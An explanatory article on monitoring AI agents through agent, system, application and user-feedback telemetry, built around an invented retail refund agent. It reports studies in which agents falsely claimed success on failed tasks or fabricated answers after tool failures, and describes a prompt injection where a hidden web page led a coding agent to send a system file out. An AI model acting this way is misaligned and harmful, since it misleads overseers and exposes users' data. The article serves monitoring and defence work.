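# Layered telemetry for AI agents: agent, system, application and user-feedback signals

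## What telemetry is and the four layers it comes from

Telemetry is data that a running system emits about itself, which its owners collect and inspect live or afterwards. Engineers have long gathered it from web servers, databases and networks. AI agents are a newer and more awkward source. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop, with some freedom over its steps. For example, it might read a request, look something up, and use the result to choose its next step, continuing until it stops. *AgentSight* (2025) describes the usual agent as having a language model, a framework that executes the tool calls, and a control loop that manages the prompts, the calls and the state between them. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does.

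An operator who wants to know whether the agent's work is any good won't find the answer in any single record.

### An invented deployment

Suppose an online retailer uses an agent to help answer customers' emails. For each email, the agent looks up the order, searches the refund policy, drafts a reply and, if a refund seems due, proposes an amount. It cannot send the reply or issue the refund. A staff member reads the draft, edits it if necessary, and sends it. The agent handles 10,000 of these tasks a week.

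Because the retailer is fictional, we can stipulate that 8% of its tasks, or 800 a week, are failures. A real operator would not know this rate. A task is a failure if a competent reviewer would reject its result, meaning the draft and the proposed refund as the agent hands them over.

The operator cannot see those 800 directly. Staff look at every draft, but they are trying to get a reply out, and nobody asks them to grade it. They miss some errors and rewrite many sentences that were fine. Grading all 10,000 tasks properly, at five minutes each, would take about 830 hours a week, or some twenty full-time reviewers. The operator therefore has to infer the failure rate from whatever records the software and the people leave behind.

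### Metrics, logs, spans and traces

The vocabulary for those leavings comes from ordinary software. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, from an open-source project whose conventions many monitoring tools share, defines four basic terms, which look like this at the retailer:

- A metric is a number aggregated over a period. Example: between 9 and 10 on Monday morning, the agent took 14 seconds on average to produce a draft.
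- A log is a timestamped message from a service. Example: "10:21:03, refund service, request rejected, missing field".
- A span is a timed record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. Example: an order lookup that began at 10:21:02, took 0.3 seconds and returned one order.
- A trace is the tree of spans that belong to one run. Example: a span for the whole email task, with two model calls, an order lookup and a policy search beneath it.

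A metric can show that something changed across thousands of tasks, but an engineer needs a trace to follow one task from start to finish. A log line may not belong to any particular request, and without a link to a trace it often lacks the context needed to explain it.

### Why a healthy system can give wrong answers

A few metrics were enough to monitor much conventional software. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of guidance from the engineers who run its services, recommends four "golden signals": latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors, and saturation (how full the service is). If a team measures all four and alerts a person when one goes wrong, its service will be "at least decently covered". Many teams also track uptime, the share of time the service responds at all.

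This works because a programmer fixed the path from input to output. The same input generally gives the same output, so tests before release can catch many of the logic errors. Many later failures happen because something breaks, such as a disk filling up or a database refusing connections, and the code then returns an error code. On the web these are HTTP status codes, where 200 means success and numbers from 400 upwards mean that something failed. Agents can fail in this visible way too. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a refund system in which one component outputs a field called "reason" while the refund service requires "refund_reason_code". The service rejects the request with a 400, and the error appears in the log, where any ordinary monitoring tool would pick it up.

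The approach has always missed failures in which a system runs but does the wrong thing. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but doesn't always put the black shoes in the cart when a customer clicks on them. Google counts a 200 response with the wrong content as an error, and warns that only end-to-end tests can detect it. Conventional teams could often treat such failures as a corner case, but operators of agents can't, because the model composes each answer afresh and the code contains no correct answer to compare it with.

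Wang and colleagues describe two hypothetical failures that success codes and completed spans don't reveal. In the first, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment but keep the old slot until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the old slot first, then finds no free one. Every tool call returns a success code, even though the agent made the calls in the wrong order. In the second, an expenses agent files a "sightseeing tour" as a conference activity and reimburses it, and every span in the trace completes normally.

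The error can also enter before the model has done anything wrong. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) report four nearly identical queries to one commercial search service, with filters for job seniority and number of employees. With the size range written as "51,200", the vendor's own format, the service returned 28,417 results. With a hyphen in place of the comma, it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter, so it had evidently ignored the filter. Writing "vice_president" instead of "vp" returned zero. All four responses came with status 200 and no error message. An agent that receives zero results cannot tell whether nothing matches or the service failed to interpret the query. The retailer's agent would be in the same position if its order search ignored a date without returning an error.

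*FailureAtlas* (2026) traces the blind spot to monitoring tools that define success at the HTTP level. If software between the customer and the model drops one of the customer's messages, and the model then invents an answer in a well-formed response, the monitoring system records a success.

In the experiments in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents gave a confident, made-up answer in between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool. When the tool refused outright, the agent mostly admitted failure. When the tool returned partial data, the agent fabricated answers more often, in up to 38% of runs.

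Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents, a setting closer to the retailer's. The agents were run 9,876 times on a benchmark that checks the final state of a database, and 1,730 runs failed. The agent claimed success at the end of 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs. For instance, it told a customer that a $686 refund had gone through when the database held no such refund. Such false claims occurred in about one in ten of all retail runs. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently, they occurred in only 3% of failures. The models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are about a year old, and the customers were simulated, so the percentages are a poor guide to any particular live system. But the results do show that an agent's own report of success is weak evidence,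 and that an independent check may help a lot.

### Four layers, and why not five or six

Response times and error codes can look perfect in a week with 800 failures, so the operator also needs other records. It is useful to sort these records by the question they help answer. For example, in one failed task at the retailer, a customer reports that a $20 bowl arrived chipped, and the agent proposes a refund of $60, the total for the whole order.

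The agent layer covers the agent's model calls, tool calls, plans and retries, and where it stopped. The trace shows that the agent looked up the order, read the policy once, and copied the $60 figure from the lookup result.

The system layer records what ran and what changed in the machines, networks and services beneath the agent. The operator collects it independently of what the agent reports. Here it includes a new release of the order service from the night before, after which the "amount" field contained the order total instead of the item price. Without that record, an engineer reading the trace would probably blame the model and start rewriting its instructions.

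The application layer covers whether the task achieved its purpose in the product or the business. If the proposal goes out unchanged, the retailer's accounts will eventually show a $40 overpayment.

The user-feedback layer covers how users responded to the result. The agent's direct users are the staff, who send its work on to customers. If a staff member spots the mistake and changes 60 to 20 before sending, no money is lost, and the edit may be the only outward sign that anything went wrong. If the mistake gets through, the customer has little reason to complain.

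This division is a convention, and others divide telemetry differently. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini et al., 2026), a review of 94 sources, uses five layers: preparation of the input data, inference (the path from input to model output), the agent's planning and tool use, the serving infrastructure, and the application and business. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) also uses five, but they are very different: the model's internal activations, its stated confidence, its observable behaviour, the synthesis of operational data, and the low-level timing of the hardware. *The 6 layers of AI observability*, a blog post by Koppenhaver for the software vendor Retool, lists application, workflow, agent, model, data and infrastructure.

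The most convenient scheme depends on what the operator controls. A company that trains its own model can make good use of a layer for the model's internal activations, but the retailer probably cannot see them if it rents a model over the internet. The four-layer division loses some detail because it has no separate layers for the model and the document search. A policy search instead appears in the agent layer as a tool call and in the system layer as a service with a version and a response time.

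The four-layer division separates a task's outcome from the user's reaction to it. Naveed and colleagues put user experience and task success in one layer, and Koppenhaver likewise groups thumbs-down ratings with task completion. But the two can differ, since the overpaid customer is content even though the task failed. An operator who combines them into one measure of success can't see where they disagree, which is often the informative part.

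### What NIST found practitioners doing

Monitoring can also be sorted by purpose. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March as NIST AI 800-4, uses six categories. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 from universities, industry and civil society, and one with 157 attendees. The team also reviewed 87 papers. Reviewers then sorted the workshop statements and excerpts from the papers into the six categories. The right-hand column below roughly maps these categories onto the four layers, but the mapping is not NIST's.

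| NIST category | NIST's question | Nearest layers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Agent, application |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | System |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | User-feedback, application |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Agent, system |
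| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Application, with agent traces as evidence |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Mostly outside all four |

Purposes and data sources match only loosely because the same data can serve more than one purpose. For example, a trace of a refund task can be used for a functionality check and later for a compliance audit. Large-scale impacts mostly fall outside the four layers because they spread across many people and organisations, and no single operator's records capture them.

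Workshop attendees described a more basic difficulty, a lack of trusted standards and guidelines for monitoring. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The same complaint appears in several of the reviewed papers. Attendees also reported scattered logs across distributed systems, telemetry that organisations collect but underuse, and a shortage of reliable correct answers to measure performance against. The retailer faced this last problem with its 800 failures. NIST took notes at the workshops but made no recordings, and the literature search stopped in June 2025, so the findings are a careful record of what practitioners found hard at that time, but they don't show how common each difficulty is.

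Some guidance has appeared since, such as NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), although its voluntary practices mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The *Technical primer* (December 2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute still described many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. The published evidence supports this. Of the 78 sources Naveed and colleagues found that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluate their monitoring in live production.

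## Agent-layer signals

Suppose the retailer built its agent with the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit from the AI company Anthropic for building agents on its Claude models. The SDK runs Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, in the background. Claude Code records the spans itself and sends them directly to the operator's monitoring system, according to Anthropic's SDK guide.

### One refund task, span by span

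The trace of the chipped-bowl task, in which the agent proposed a refund of $60 for a $20 item, might look like this, with invented timings:

```
Email task                            55.2 s
├─ Model call                          2.1 s   stop reason: tool_use
├─ Tool: order lookup                  0.3 s   success
├─ Model call                          1.8 s   stop reason: tool_use
├─ Tool: open customer's photo        41.0 s
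│  ├─ Wait for permission             40.0 s   accept
│  └─ Execution                        1.0 s   success
├─ Model call                          2.0 s   stop reason: tool_use
├─ Tool: policy subagent               4.5 s
│  ├─ Model call                       1.6 s   stop reason: tool_use
│  ├─ Tool: policy search              0.8 s   success
│  └─ Model call                       2.1 s   stop reason: end_turn
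└─ Model call                          3.5 s   stop reason: end_turn
```

A subagent is a second agent that the first one starts for part of the job. Here, that part is finding the rule on damaged goods. At this retailer, the agent needs a staff member's permission to open a customer's photo.

The field names below come from Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the reference for Claude Code's telemetry.

| Record | Fields to keep | Faults they can expose |
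|---|---|---|
| Agent invocation (`claude_code.interaction`) | Duration, session identifier | Tasks that stall or run far longer than usual |
| Model call (`claude_code.llm_request`) | Model, token counts, attempts, success, error class, stop reason | Failing provider, cut-off drafts, refusals, unplanned change of model |
| Tool call (`claude_code.tool`) | Tool name, call identifier, size of result; arguments and result where policy allows | Wrong tool, repeated calls, empty results |
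| Permission wait (`claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user`) | Duration, decision, source of the decision | Slow approvals, attempts at actions that staff refuse |
| Tool execution (`claude_code.tool.execution`) | Duration, success, error class | Broken tools, malformed arguments |
| Subagent (spans nested under a tool call) | Agent and parent identifiers, number of tool calls, final model | Runaway delegation, duplicated work |
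| Context summary (`claude_code.compaction`, a log event) | Trigger, success, tokens before and after | Instructions lost from a long thread |

Claude Code sets an error status only on spans for model calls, tool executions and hooks (scripts that the operator attaches to the agent's actions). All other spans end with the status "unset", even if an operation within them fails. An alert for failed top-level spans will therefore never trigger.

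The stop reason shows why a model call ended. `tool_use` means the model requested a tool, and `end_turn` means it finished on its own. `max_tokens` means the output reached its length limit (a token is a word or part of a word), so a draft may break off mid-sentence. A `refusal` arrives as a successful response, so it triggers no error event, and Claude Code logs a separate refusal event. `end_turn` is the normal ending, but it doesn't show that the agent did everything it should have. Wang and colleagues list stopping too early as a common agent fault, along with the opposite, where an agent keeps handing work to subagents until it hits a depth or time limit.

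Retries can also hide failures. By default, Claude Code retries a failed model request up to ten times and logs an error only once it gives up. A request that succeeds on the ninth attempt leaves nothing in the error log, but it appears in the trace as a slow span with an attempt count of nine.

The photo call took 41 seconds, 40 of which were spent waiting for the staff member. Without a separate span for the wait, an engineer might look for a fault in the photo service. The recorded source of a permission decision can also be misleading. In SDK sessions, `user_permanent` covers both the user's choice of "don't ask again" and every later call that matches the saved rule. An operator who counts those records as human approvals will overestimate how often a person reviewed a call.

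The event that marks the end of a subagent's run has a `total_tokens` field, which counts only the tokens in the subagent's last model request. For the whole run's total, Anthropic directs operators to a separate token counter.

When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. The thread in the bowl task is too short to need this context summarisation. In a longer thread, if a customer wrote "please don't refund the vase" thirty messages ago, the summary may omit it. A compaction event that shrinks 150,000 tokens to 8,000 just before a bad draft is a good place to start looking, although it shows only how much text was removed, not which text.

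Wang and colleagues sort the faults of a single agent into reasoning, action, memory and security. Tool executions expose many action faults, compaction events may indicate memory faults, and permission records can reveal some security faults. Reasoning faults have no span of their own. In the bowl task, every call succeeded, every stop reason was normal and the staff member granted permission. By default, the trace also omits the $60 figure, because Claude Code leaves out prompts, tool arguments and results unless the operator turns them on. Without that content, the trace of this failure looks just like the trace of a correct refund. The later discussion of joining records covers what content to capture and how to protect it.

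Some traces also go missing. Claude Code sends spans in batches, every five seconds by default, and any unsent spans are lost if the process dies. If the monitoring system is unreachable, the agent keeps running and by default drops the data without notifying the application. Crashed tasks are therefore the most likely to have incomplete traces, and a failure rate computed only from complete traces will probably be too low. The retailer can detect this by comparing the number of emails it passed to the agent with the number of finished traces.

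### OpenTelemetry's names for the same steps

Claude Code's span names are specific to Anthropic, so switching toolkits would break any dashboard built on them. To avoid this, OpenTelemetry publishes semantic conventions, which are shared names for spans and their fields. Its generative AI conventions use the field `gen_ai.operation.name` to record the kind of step. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines `create_agent` and `invoke_agent`. A model call is usually `chat`, a tool call is `execute_tool`, and a document search can be `retrieval`. OpenTelemetry's field registry, *Gen AI*, adds `invoke_workflow`. Wang (2026) also lists `plan` in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry. The retailer's top-level span would be called something like `invoke_agent refund-helper`, with `execute_tool order_lookup` beneath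 it. None of the listed operations represents waiting for permission.

The conventions also grade the fields by how firmly they call for them:

- Required: the operation name on every span, and the provider's name on agent and model spans.
- Required under a condition: the type of error if the step failed, the requested model if known, and the agent's name, version and conversation identifier where they exist.
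- Recommended: the model that actually responded, token counts, the reason for stopping, and the tool's name and call identifier.
- Opt-in: system instructions, messages to and from the model, tool definitions, and the arguments and results of tool calls.

Both the requested model's name and the responding model's name are worth storing. If they start to differ in a new way, the provider may have changed the model behind the requested name. The provider field is less reliable, because many services imitate OpenAI's interface and the software that writes the span can only record its best guess.

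The retailer's error would show in the opt-in fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default, since they tend to be large and sensitive. That is reasonable, but a team that accepts the defaults gets traces that are much more useful for diagnosing a slow task than a wrong result. The conventions include an event for recording scores from automated graders (covered under the application layer), but something else has to produce the scores.

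These conventions are not yet stable. The vendor Greptime (2026) lists changes to them in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and changed how chat history is stored. Version 1.41 added reasoning tokens and split the `invoke_agent` span into one for remote agents and one for agents in the same process. In June 2026, with version 1.42.0, the project moved all of its generative-AI conventions to a separate repository so that they could change on their own schedule. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice left at the old address, confirms that nobody maintains the old page any more. According to Wang, the conventions were labelled "Development" in the new repository and had no official release by 21 August. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News*, a monthly digest, reports the June move and mentions no stable release up to October.

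Claude Code's model spans, for example, still use the old name `gen_ai.system`. They adopt a few of the shared fields, such as the requested model and the reasons for stopping, but Anthropic's reference lists no `gen_ai.operation.name`, so a search for `execute_tool` in that field would probably miss every tool call. Token counts also differ, because OpenTelemetry's input-token field should include tokens read from a cache, whereas Claude Code reports cache reads and writes in separate fields. Claude Code records retries and tool contents as span events, which Datadog says OpenTelemetry deprecated in March 2026.

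An operator can still adopt the vocabulary now. It helps to store the version of the conventions with the data and to do all renaming in one place, so that the next change means editing one file instead of many dashboards. In May 2026, the OpenTelemetry Collector, which receives and forwards telemetry, gained a component for normalising generative-AI data.

### Four measures and how they mislead

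An engineer can read one trace but needs summary figures for 10,000 a week. In the table, a step is one model call or one tool call, including calls made by subagents. For task i, the agent requested cᵢ tool calls, of which dᵢ were distinct. Two calls count as the same if both the tool and the arguments match. The figures for the retailer are invented.

| Measure | Formula | One week at the retailer |
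|---|---|---|
| Tool error rate | Failed tool executions ÷ tool calls that ran | 588 ÷ 39,200 = 1.5% |
| Repeated-call rate | Σ(cᵢ − dᵢ) ÷ Σcᵢ | 1,000 ÷ 40,000 = 2.5% |
| Steps per task | (Model calls + tool calls) ÷ tasks | 100,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10 |
| Cost per successful task | Cost of all tasks ÷ successful tasks | $500 ÷ 9,200 = 5.4 cents |

In one week, the agent requested 40,000 tool calls. Staff or permission rules rejected 800 of them, and 588 of the remaining 39,200 failed. Claude Code produces no result event for a rejected call, so a team that counts only result events gets an error rate of 588 ÷ 39,200, or 1.5%. A team that also counts rejections as errors gets 1,388 ÷ 40,000, or 3.5%. Two teams can therefore report very different rates without either making a mistake.

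A bigger problem is that the tool error rate counts only errors that tools report. When the order service began returning the order total instead of the item price, its lookups still succeeded, so the rate didn't change. The rate also falls if the agent stops opening photos because the photo service often fails, even though the agent then judges damage without seeing it. Conversely, some errors are harmless. An agent that mistypes an order number, receives an error and corrects it may still complete the task.

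Repeated calls often mean that the agent is stuck. If it makes eight tool calls and five of them are the same policy search, then c = 8, d = 4 and half its calls are repeats. But averages hide how repeats are spread across tasks. Twenty tasks with 50 repeats each and 1,000 tasks with one repeat each both add 1,000 repeats to the week. The first pattern is a serious loop in a few tasks, while the second may just be the agent rechecking an order before it answers. Counting the tasks with more than, say, five repeats would distinguish the two patterns.

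The measure also requires logging the arguments, which is off by default. Even with logging on, Claude Code's events cut any argument longer than 512 characters, so two long queries that differ only near the end can look identical. Conversely, when an agent retries a search with trivial changes, such as a hyphen in place of a comma, the calls count as distinct even if the agent is just as stuck.

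Fewer steps per task make the agent faster and cheaper to run, but the count can also fall because the agent skips necessary work. In the bowl task, consulting the policy took five of the ten steps: the main agent's request for a subagent, the call that started it, and the subagent's two model calls and search. Suppose new instructions lead the agent to skip the policy in 40% of tasks. The average falls from 10 steps to 8, which looks like a 20% gain in efficiency on a dashboard, but the agent is now guessing at the refund rules in 4,000 emails a week.

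A better companion measure is the share of refund proposals that follow at least one policy search, which would fall sharply in this example. But the agent can run the search and ignore the result, and the agent in the bowl task did consult the policy. The average also changes with the mix of work. After a big sale, many simple "where is my parcel?" emails will lower it even if the agent behaves the same way.

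If an agent runs 10,000 tasks a week at 5 cents each, the weekly cost is $500. If 800 of those tasks fail, the cost per successful task is 5.4 cents. Agent-layer signals don't include the number of successes, so the operator must estimate it from other records. The agent's own claims would be a poor substitute, because the agents in Advani's tests often claimed success in failed runs.

Even when successes are counted perfectly, cost per success can make the worse agent look better. Over 10,000 tasks, a cheaper model that costs 4 cents a task and fails 20% of the time costs $400 ÷ 8,000, or 5 cents per success. That is less than the current model, but the cheaper model produces 2,000 failures instead of 800. If each failure costs the retailer $1 in staff time and overpayments, the full cost per success is 14 cents for the current model and 30 cents for the cheaper one.

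Software updates can also change these figures. Before version 2.1.214, Claude Code overstated cost and token counts on some gateway connections, by about one full request for each extra message that carried usage data. An affected operator who upgraded would have seen reported cost drop suddenly with no change in the agent's behavior. Claude Code omits its version number from metrics by default, but it is worth including so that operators can identify such shifts. The cost metrics are still estimates, and Anthropic refers customers to their provider's billing data for exact amounts.

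### Locating the fault in a trace

An operator who knows that a task failed still has to find the step that went wrong. Researchers built two benchmarks for this in 2025. For *Who&When*, annotators marked the agent at fault and the decisive step in logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. For *TRAIL*, annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% at identifying both an error's location and its type.

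The models behind those scores date from early 2025 or before. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the scores can't be used to judge how well a current model would do. Nor can they be used to judge how good people are at the task, because both benchmarks treat the annotators' answers as correct.

Even with newer models, a failure may have no single faulty step. Wang and colleagues object that *Who&When* places faults at particular steps during the run. Some faults arise earlier, when a system sets up the wrong workflow, and others at the end, when it accepts unfinished work as complete. When several agents work together, the cause may be a poor division of labour, even if each agent does its own part properly.

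The bowl task is ambiguous in a similar way. An engineer who reads only the trace might blame the last model call, where the agent wrote $60 for one bowl. The same engineer would probably blame the lookup after also reading the order service's release notes. Someone else might say that the agent should have compared the amount with the price in the customer's email. All three diagnoses are defensible, and they lead to different repairs.

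An operator can test how accurately engineers and a model locate faults in its own traces. The retailer could take 100 good traces and plant one known fault in each, for example by altering a price in a lookup result or removing a policy search and rewriting the steps that follow. It could then ask engineers and a model to find the faulty step. With ten steps in a typical trace, random guessing would score about 10%. On 100 traces, a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, which is small enough to distinguish it from guessing. Planted faults are tidier than real ones, so both the engineers and the model would probably score lower on real faults.

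### The agent's reasoning and final report

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and most agents end with a message about what they did. Both can save an engineer a lot of time.

The agent's reasoning can reveal assumptions that no span contains. If the agent writes "the policy search returned nothing, so I will assume 30 days", that sentence shows the engineer the fault. Reasoning that mentions no problem is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the model that makes the mistakes also writes the reasoning and may leave out some of what influenced the answer. In the bowl task, for example, the agent might write "the order amount is $60, so the refund is $60", which accurately describes what it did but repeats the error without any sign of doubt.

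The operator may not have the reasoning anyway. Claude Code omits it from the response text it can export and redacts it from the full copies of requests and responses that an operator can choose to store. Wang points out that OpenTelemetry's agent spans don't expose it either.

Final reports are easier to obtain, but a report that reads well may omit problems the agent ran into. For example, an agent that could not open a customer's photo might still draft a confident reply without mentioning the photo.

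As a simple remedy, the retailer could require the agent to attach a short note for staff to each draft, listing the records it consulted and anything it could not do.

The operator can then check the notes against the traces:

Omission rate = tasks whose note leaves out an unresolved tool failure ÷ tasks with an unresolved tool failure

Suppose that in one week a tool the agent needed failed and never recovered in 150 tasks, and the agent mentioned the problem in its note in 120 of them. The omission rate is 30 ÷ 150, or 20%. The check takes little work because both records already exist, but it covers only failures that a tool reported. No tool reported a failure in the bowl task, so the note could be complete by this standard even though the refund was $40 too high.

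## System-layer signals

System-layer records show whether the machines and services beneath the agent are working properly, and they provide evidence of what the agent did that doesn't come from the agent. Engineers have measured service health for decades, and most of their methods carry over to agents. An independent record of the effects of the agent's actions takes more work to build, but it can reveal, for example, that the agent reported a refund that was never paid.

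### Service health

| Signal | What it measures | What a rise may mean at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Latency percentiles | Time within which a given share of tasks finish | Slow lookups, long email threads |
| Time to first token | Delay between a model request and the first piece of output | Overloaded provider, longer prompts |
| Rate-limit errors | Requests the provider refuses because the operator has exceeded its quota | A busy morning, or one looping task that uses up the quota |
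| Timeouts | Requests that get no answer within a set time | Slow photo or order service |
| Queue length | Emails waiting for the agent | More emails than the agent can handle |
| Token use | Text the model reads and writes per task | Long threads, loops, oversized tool results |
| Failed tool connections | Attempts to reach a tool that never get through | Expired password, network fault |

The 95th percentile of latency, or p95, is the time within which 95% of tasks finish. Suppose 9,600 of the retailer's 10,000 weekly tasks take 10 seconds each, and the other 400, which involve long threads and several photos, take 110. The average is 14 seconds, which looks fine. The p95 is only 10 seconds because the slow tasks make up just 4% of the total, but the p99 is 110. If the slow tasks then double to 220 seconds, the average rises to 18.4, which an engineer could easily mistake for a slight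 slowdown across all tasks.

A task that never finishes has no duration, so it is missing from all these figures. A separate count of tasks running for more than, say, five minutes will catch it. Time spent waiting for people, such as the 40 seconds in the bowl task, also needs its own figure.

Small delays add up over an agent's many model calls. The agent made six calls in the bowl task, so an extra two seconds before each first token would add 12 seconds. Queues can cause much longer delays, and measured latency leaves them out if the clock starts only when the agent picks up a task. If emails arrive at 600 an hour after a sale and the agent can finish 500 an hour, the queue grows by 100 an hour. After three hours, a new email waits 36 minutes before the agent picks it up.

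Failed tool connections need a separate count because the tool error rate can miss them. If the policy search tool is unreachable when the agent starts, the agent may run without it and never call it, so no tool error is recorded.

Google Cloud recommends many of these measures in its agent documentation, and its monitoring service calculates figures such as error rates and token use from the agent's traces. Anything missing from the traces is also missing from those figures, so request counts from a network gateway and token counts from the provider's bill are useful for checking them.

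The retailer should also log every software release. All the signals in the table could have looked normal after the release that caused the error in the bowl task.

### Faults hidden by retries and fallback models

If each attempt at a model request fails independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability pⁿ. Claude Code retries up to ten times by default, so a request gets up to eleven attempts. Even if 20% of attempts fail, the chance that all eleven fail is 0.2¹¹, or about 2 in 100 million.

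The retailer's agent makes 60,000 model calls a week. At a 20% failure rate, it would need about 75,000 attempts, and 15,000 would fail, but the log of final errors would almost certainly be empty. In practice, failures tend to cluster during outages, so a few requests would probably exhaust their retries. The operator would still learn much more from the first-attempt success rate, 80% here, than from the final success rate of nearly 100%.

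An operator can also set up a fallback model, which takes over when the main one is unavailable. Suppose the main model fails on 8% of tasks and a cheaper fallback fails on 20%. On a day when the fallback handles 40% of the work, the expected failure rate is 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 20% = 12.8%. Every email still gets a draft, so there is no visible outage, but the operator would see the problem in the share of tasks each model handled.

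Some developers try to combine service health with signs of output quality. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) combined 20 signals, such as processor load, retries and the consistency of outputs, into one score and forecast it eight hours ahead. Over 15 days and six agents, the best forecasts were off by an average of 1.2 points out of 100. This small error doesn't show that the score can predict bad work, because Liu compared the forecasts with later values of the same score and there were only two episodes of deterioration in that time.

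### An independent record of effects

Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, distinguish between what an agent's software reports and what the machine records. If a trace contains a shell command, for instance, that doesn't prove the command ran. An operator can look for the effects themselves in several places:

- The operating system can record each program that the agent starts, including programs started by other programs.
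- It can also record which files those programs open or change.
- A firewall or network gateway can log the servers they connect to.
- A database's audit log can show which account changed which row, and when.
- The service that issues passwords and access keys can log each use of them.

The retailer's agent mostly calls a few known services, so the database and credential logs are probably the most useful. A coding agent is harder to follow because it can run almost any command, and one command may start dozens of programs that never appear in the agent's trace. For such agents, researchers have built tools that record operating system events.

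### AgentSight, step by step

*AgentSight*, an open-source tool, observes an agent from outside, without changing the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Other programs must send the kernel requests, called system calls, to open a file, start a program or use the network. An engineer with sufficient privileges can attach an eBPF program that runs each time a given system call occurs.

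*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that loading an eBPF program requires no reboot and no change to the kernel. The program also runs separately from the agent, which makes it harder for a compromised agent to interfere with it. The kernel checks each program before loading it and, according to *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), rejects any that it can't show to be safe, for example because the program might run forever or read memory it shouldn't.

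AgentSight then works in four steps:

1. It captures the model traffic. The agent encrypts its requests, so a copy taken from the network would be unreadable. AgentSight instead attaches probes to the functions that send and receive data in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL. There it can copy each prompt before encryption and each response after decryption.
2. It captures system events. Other probes record when a program starts, opens a file or connects to a server. A filter in the kernel keeps events from the agent and all the programs descended from it, and discards the rest.
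3. It links the two streams. It checks whether the program descends from the agent, whether the event came shortly after a model response (within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds), and whether the same filename, web address or command appears in both.
4. It passes the combined log to a second language model, which looks for signs of an attack or wasted work.

For example, suppose the model's response contains the command `python report.py`, and 200 milliseconds later a descendant of the agent process starts Python with that file. The command, timing and process ancestry all match, so linking the new process to the response is fairly safe.

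The developers tried AgentSight on three cases. In the first, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model correctly identified the attack. In the second case, a research agent kept repeating a web search with the wrong arguments. AgentSight detected the loop, although a count of repeated calls in the agent's trace would have found it too. The third case involved six coding agents and 3,153 events. Here the system records were more useful because they showed that agents were delaying each other by locking the same files, which would be hard to see in any one agent's trace. The developers didn't measure how often AgentSight misses an attack or raises a false alarm.

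AgentSight slowed Claude Code by 3.4% when it studied a code repository, 4.9% when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled a project, an average of 2.9%. The developers ran each task only three times with the tool and three times without it. The difference for code writing was 1.1 seconds, and a model's response time can easily vary by that much. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later ran similar tasks five times each on a newer version of Claude Code and measured slowdowns of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, again averaging 2.9%. A slowdown of a few percent therefore seems about right for this kind of work.

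### Effects that outlast the agent

AgentSight loses track of an effect if it occurs much later or in a program that the agent didn't start. Suppose an agent adds a line to a file of approved refunds, and a separate program reads the file at midnight and pays them. The payment program isn't a descendant of the agent, and hours have passed since the model's response.

AgentLoupe, Bao and colleagues' tool, handles this by labeling each model interaction. Programs that the agent starts inherit the label, as do the files they write and any programs that later open those files. The midnight payment would therefore carry the label of the model interaction that approved it. In two staged attacks, one of which crossed from one agent session into another, AgentLoupe traced the later actions back to the right interaction.

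Cui and colleagues use similar labels in Agent-Warden but do not capture the model traffic. They compared it with Langfuse, a tool that records an agent's own traces, in a test where a separate program read a file that the agent's script had written and renamed. The Langfuse trace ended at the agent, while Agent-Warden followed the file to the other program in all 30 runs of each configuration. Every run used the same planned sequence, so the test shows that Agent-Warden is consistent, but not how well it tracks unfamiliar behaviour.

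Labels can also spread too far. If a program reads one labelled file and then takes a hundred unrelated actions, all hundred may be attributed to the agent. Bao and colleagues limit the spread by starting a new label at each independent prompt, but they haven't yet measured how often labels are wrong or missing. Agent-Warden deliberately links a parent program to whatever its child did, even if the parent never used the result. It also loses its file labels when the machine restarts.

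Wong and Chen take a more cautious approach in ExecWeave, since blaming the wrong agent can do more damage than admitting that the cause is unknown. Their tool links a logged command to a program only if exactly one program fits within a short window, three seconds by default. It can still make a wrong link if it never saw the right program and another one happens to fit. This is a real risk with ExecWeave's portable version, which checks for running programs at intervals. In a test with 30 programs that lasted about 16 milliseconds each, it caught 18 when it checked every 20 milliseconds and none when it checked every half second.

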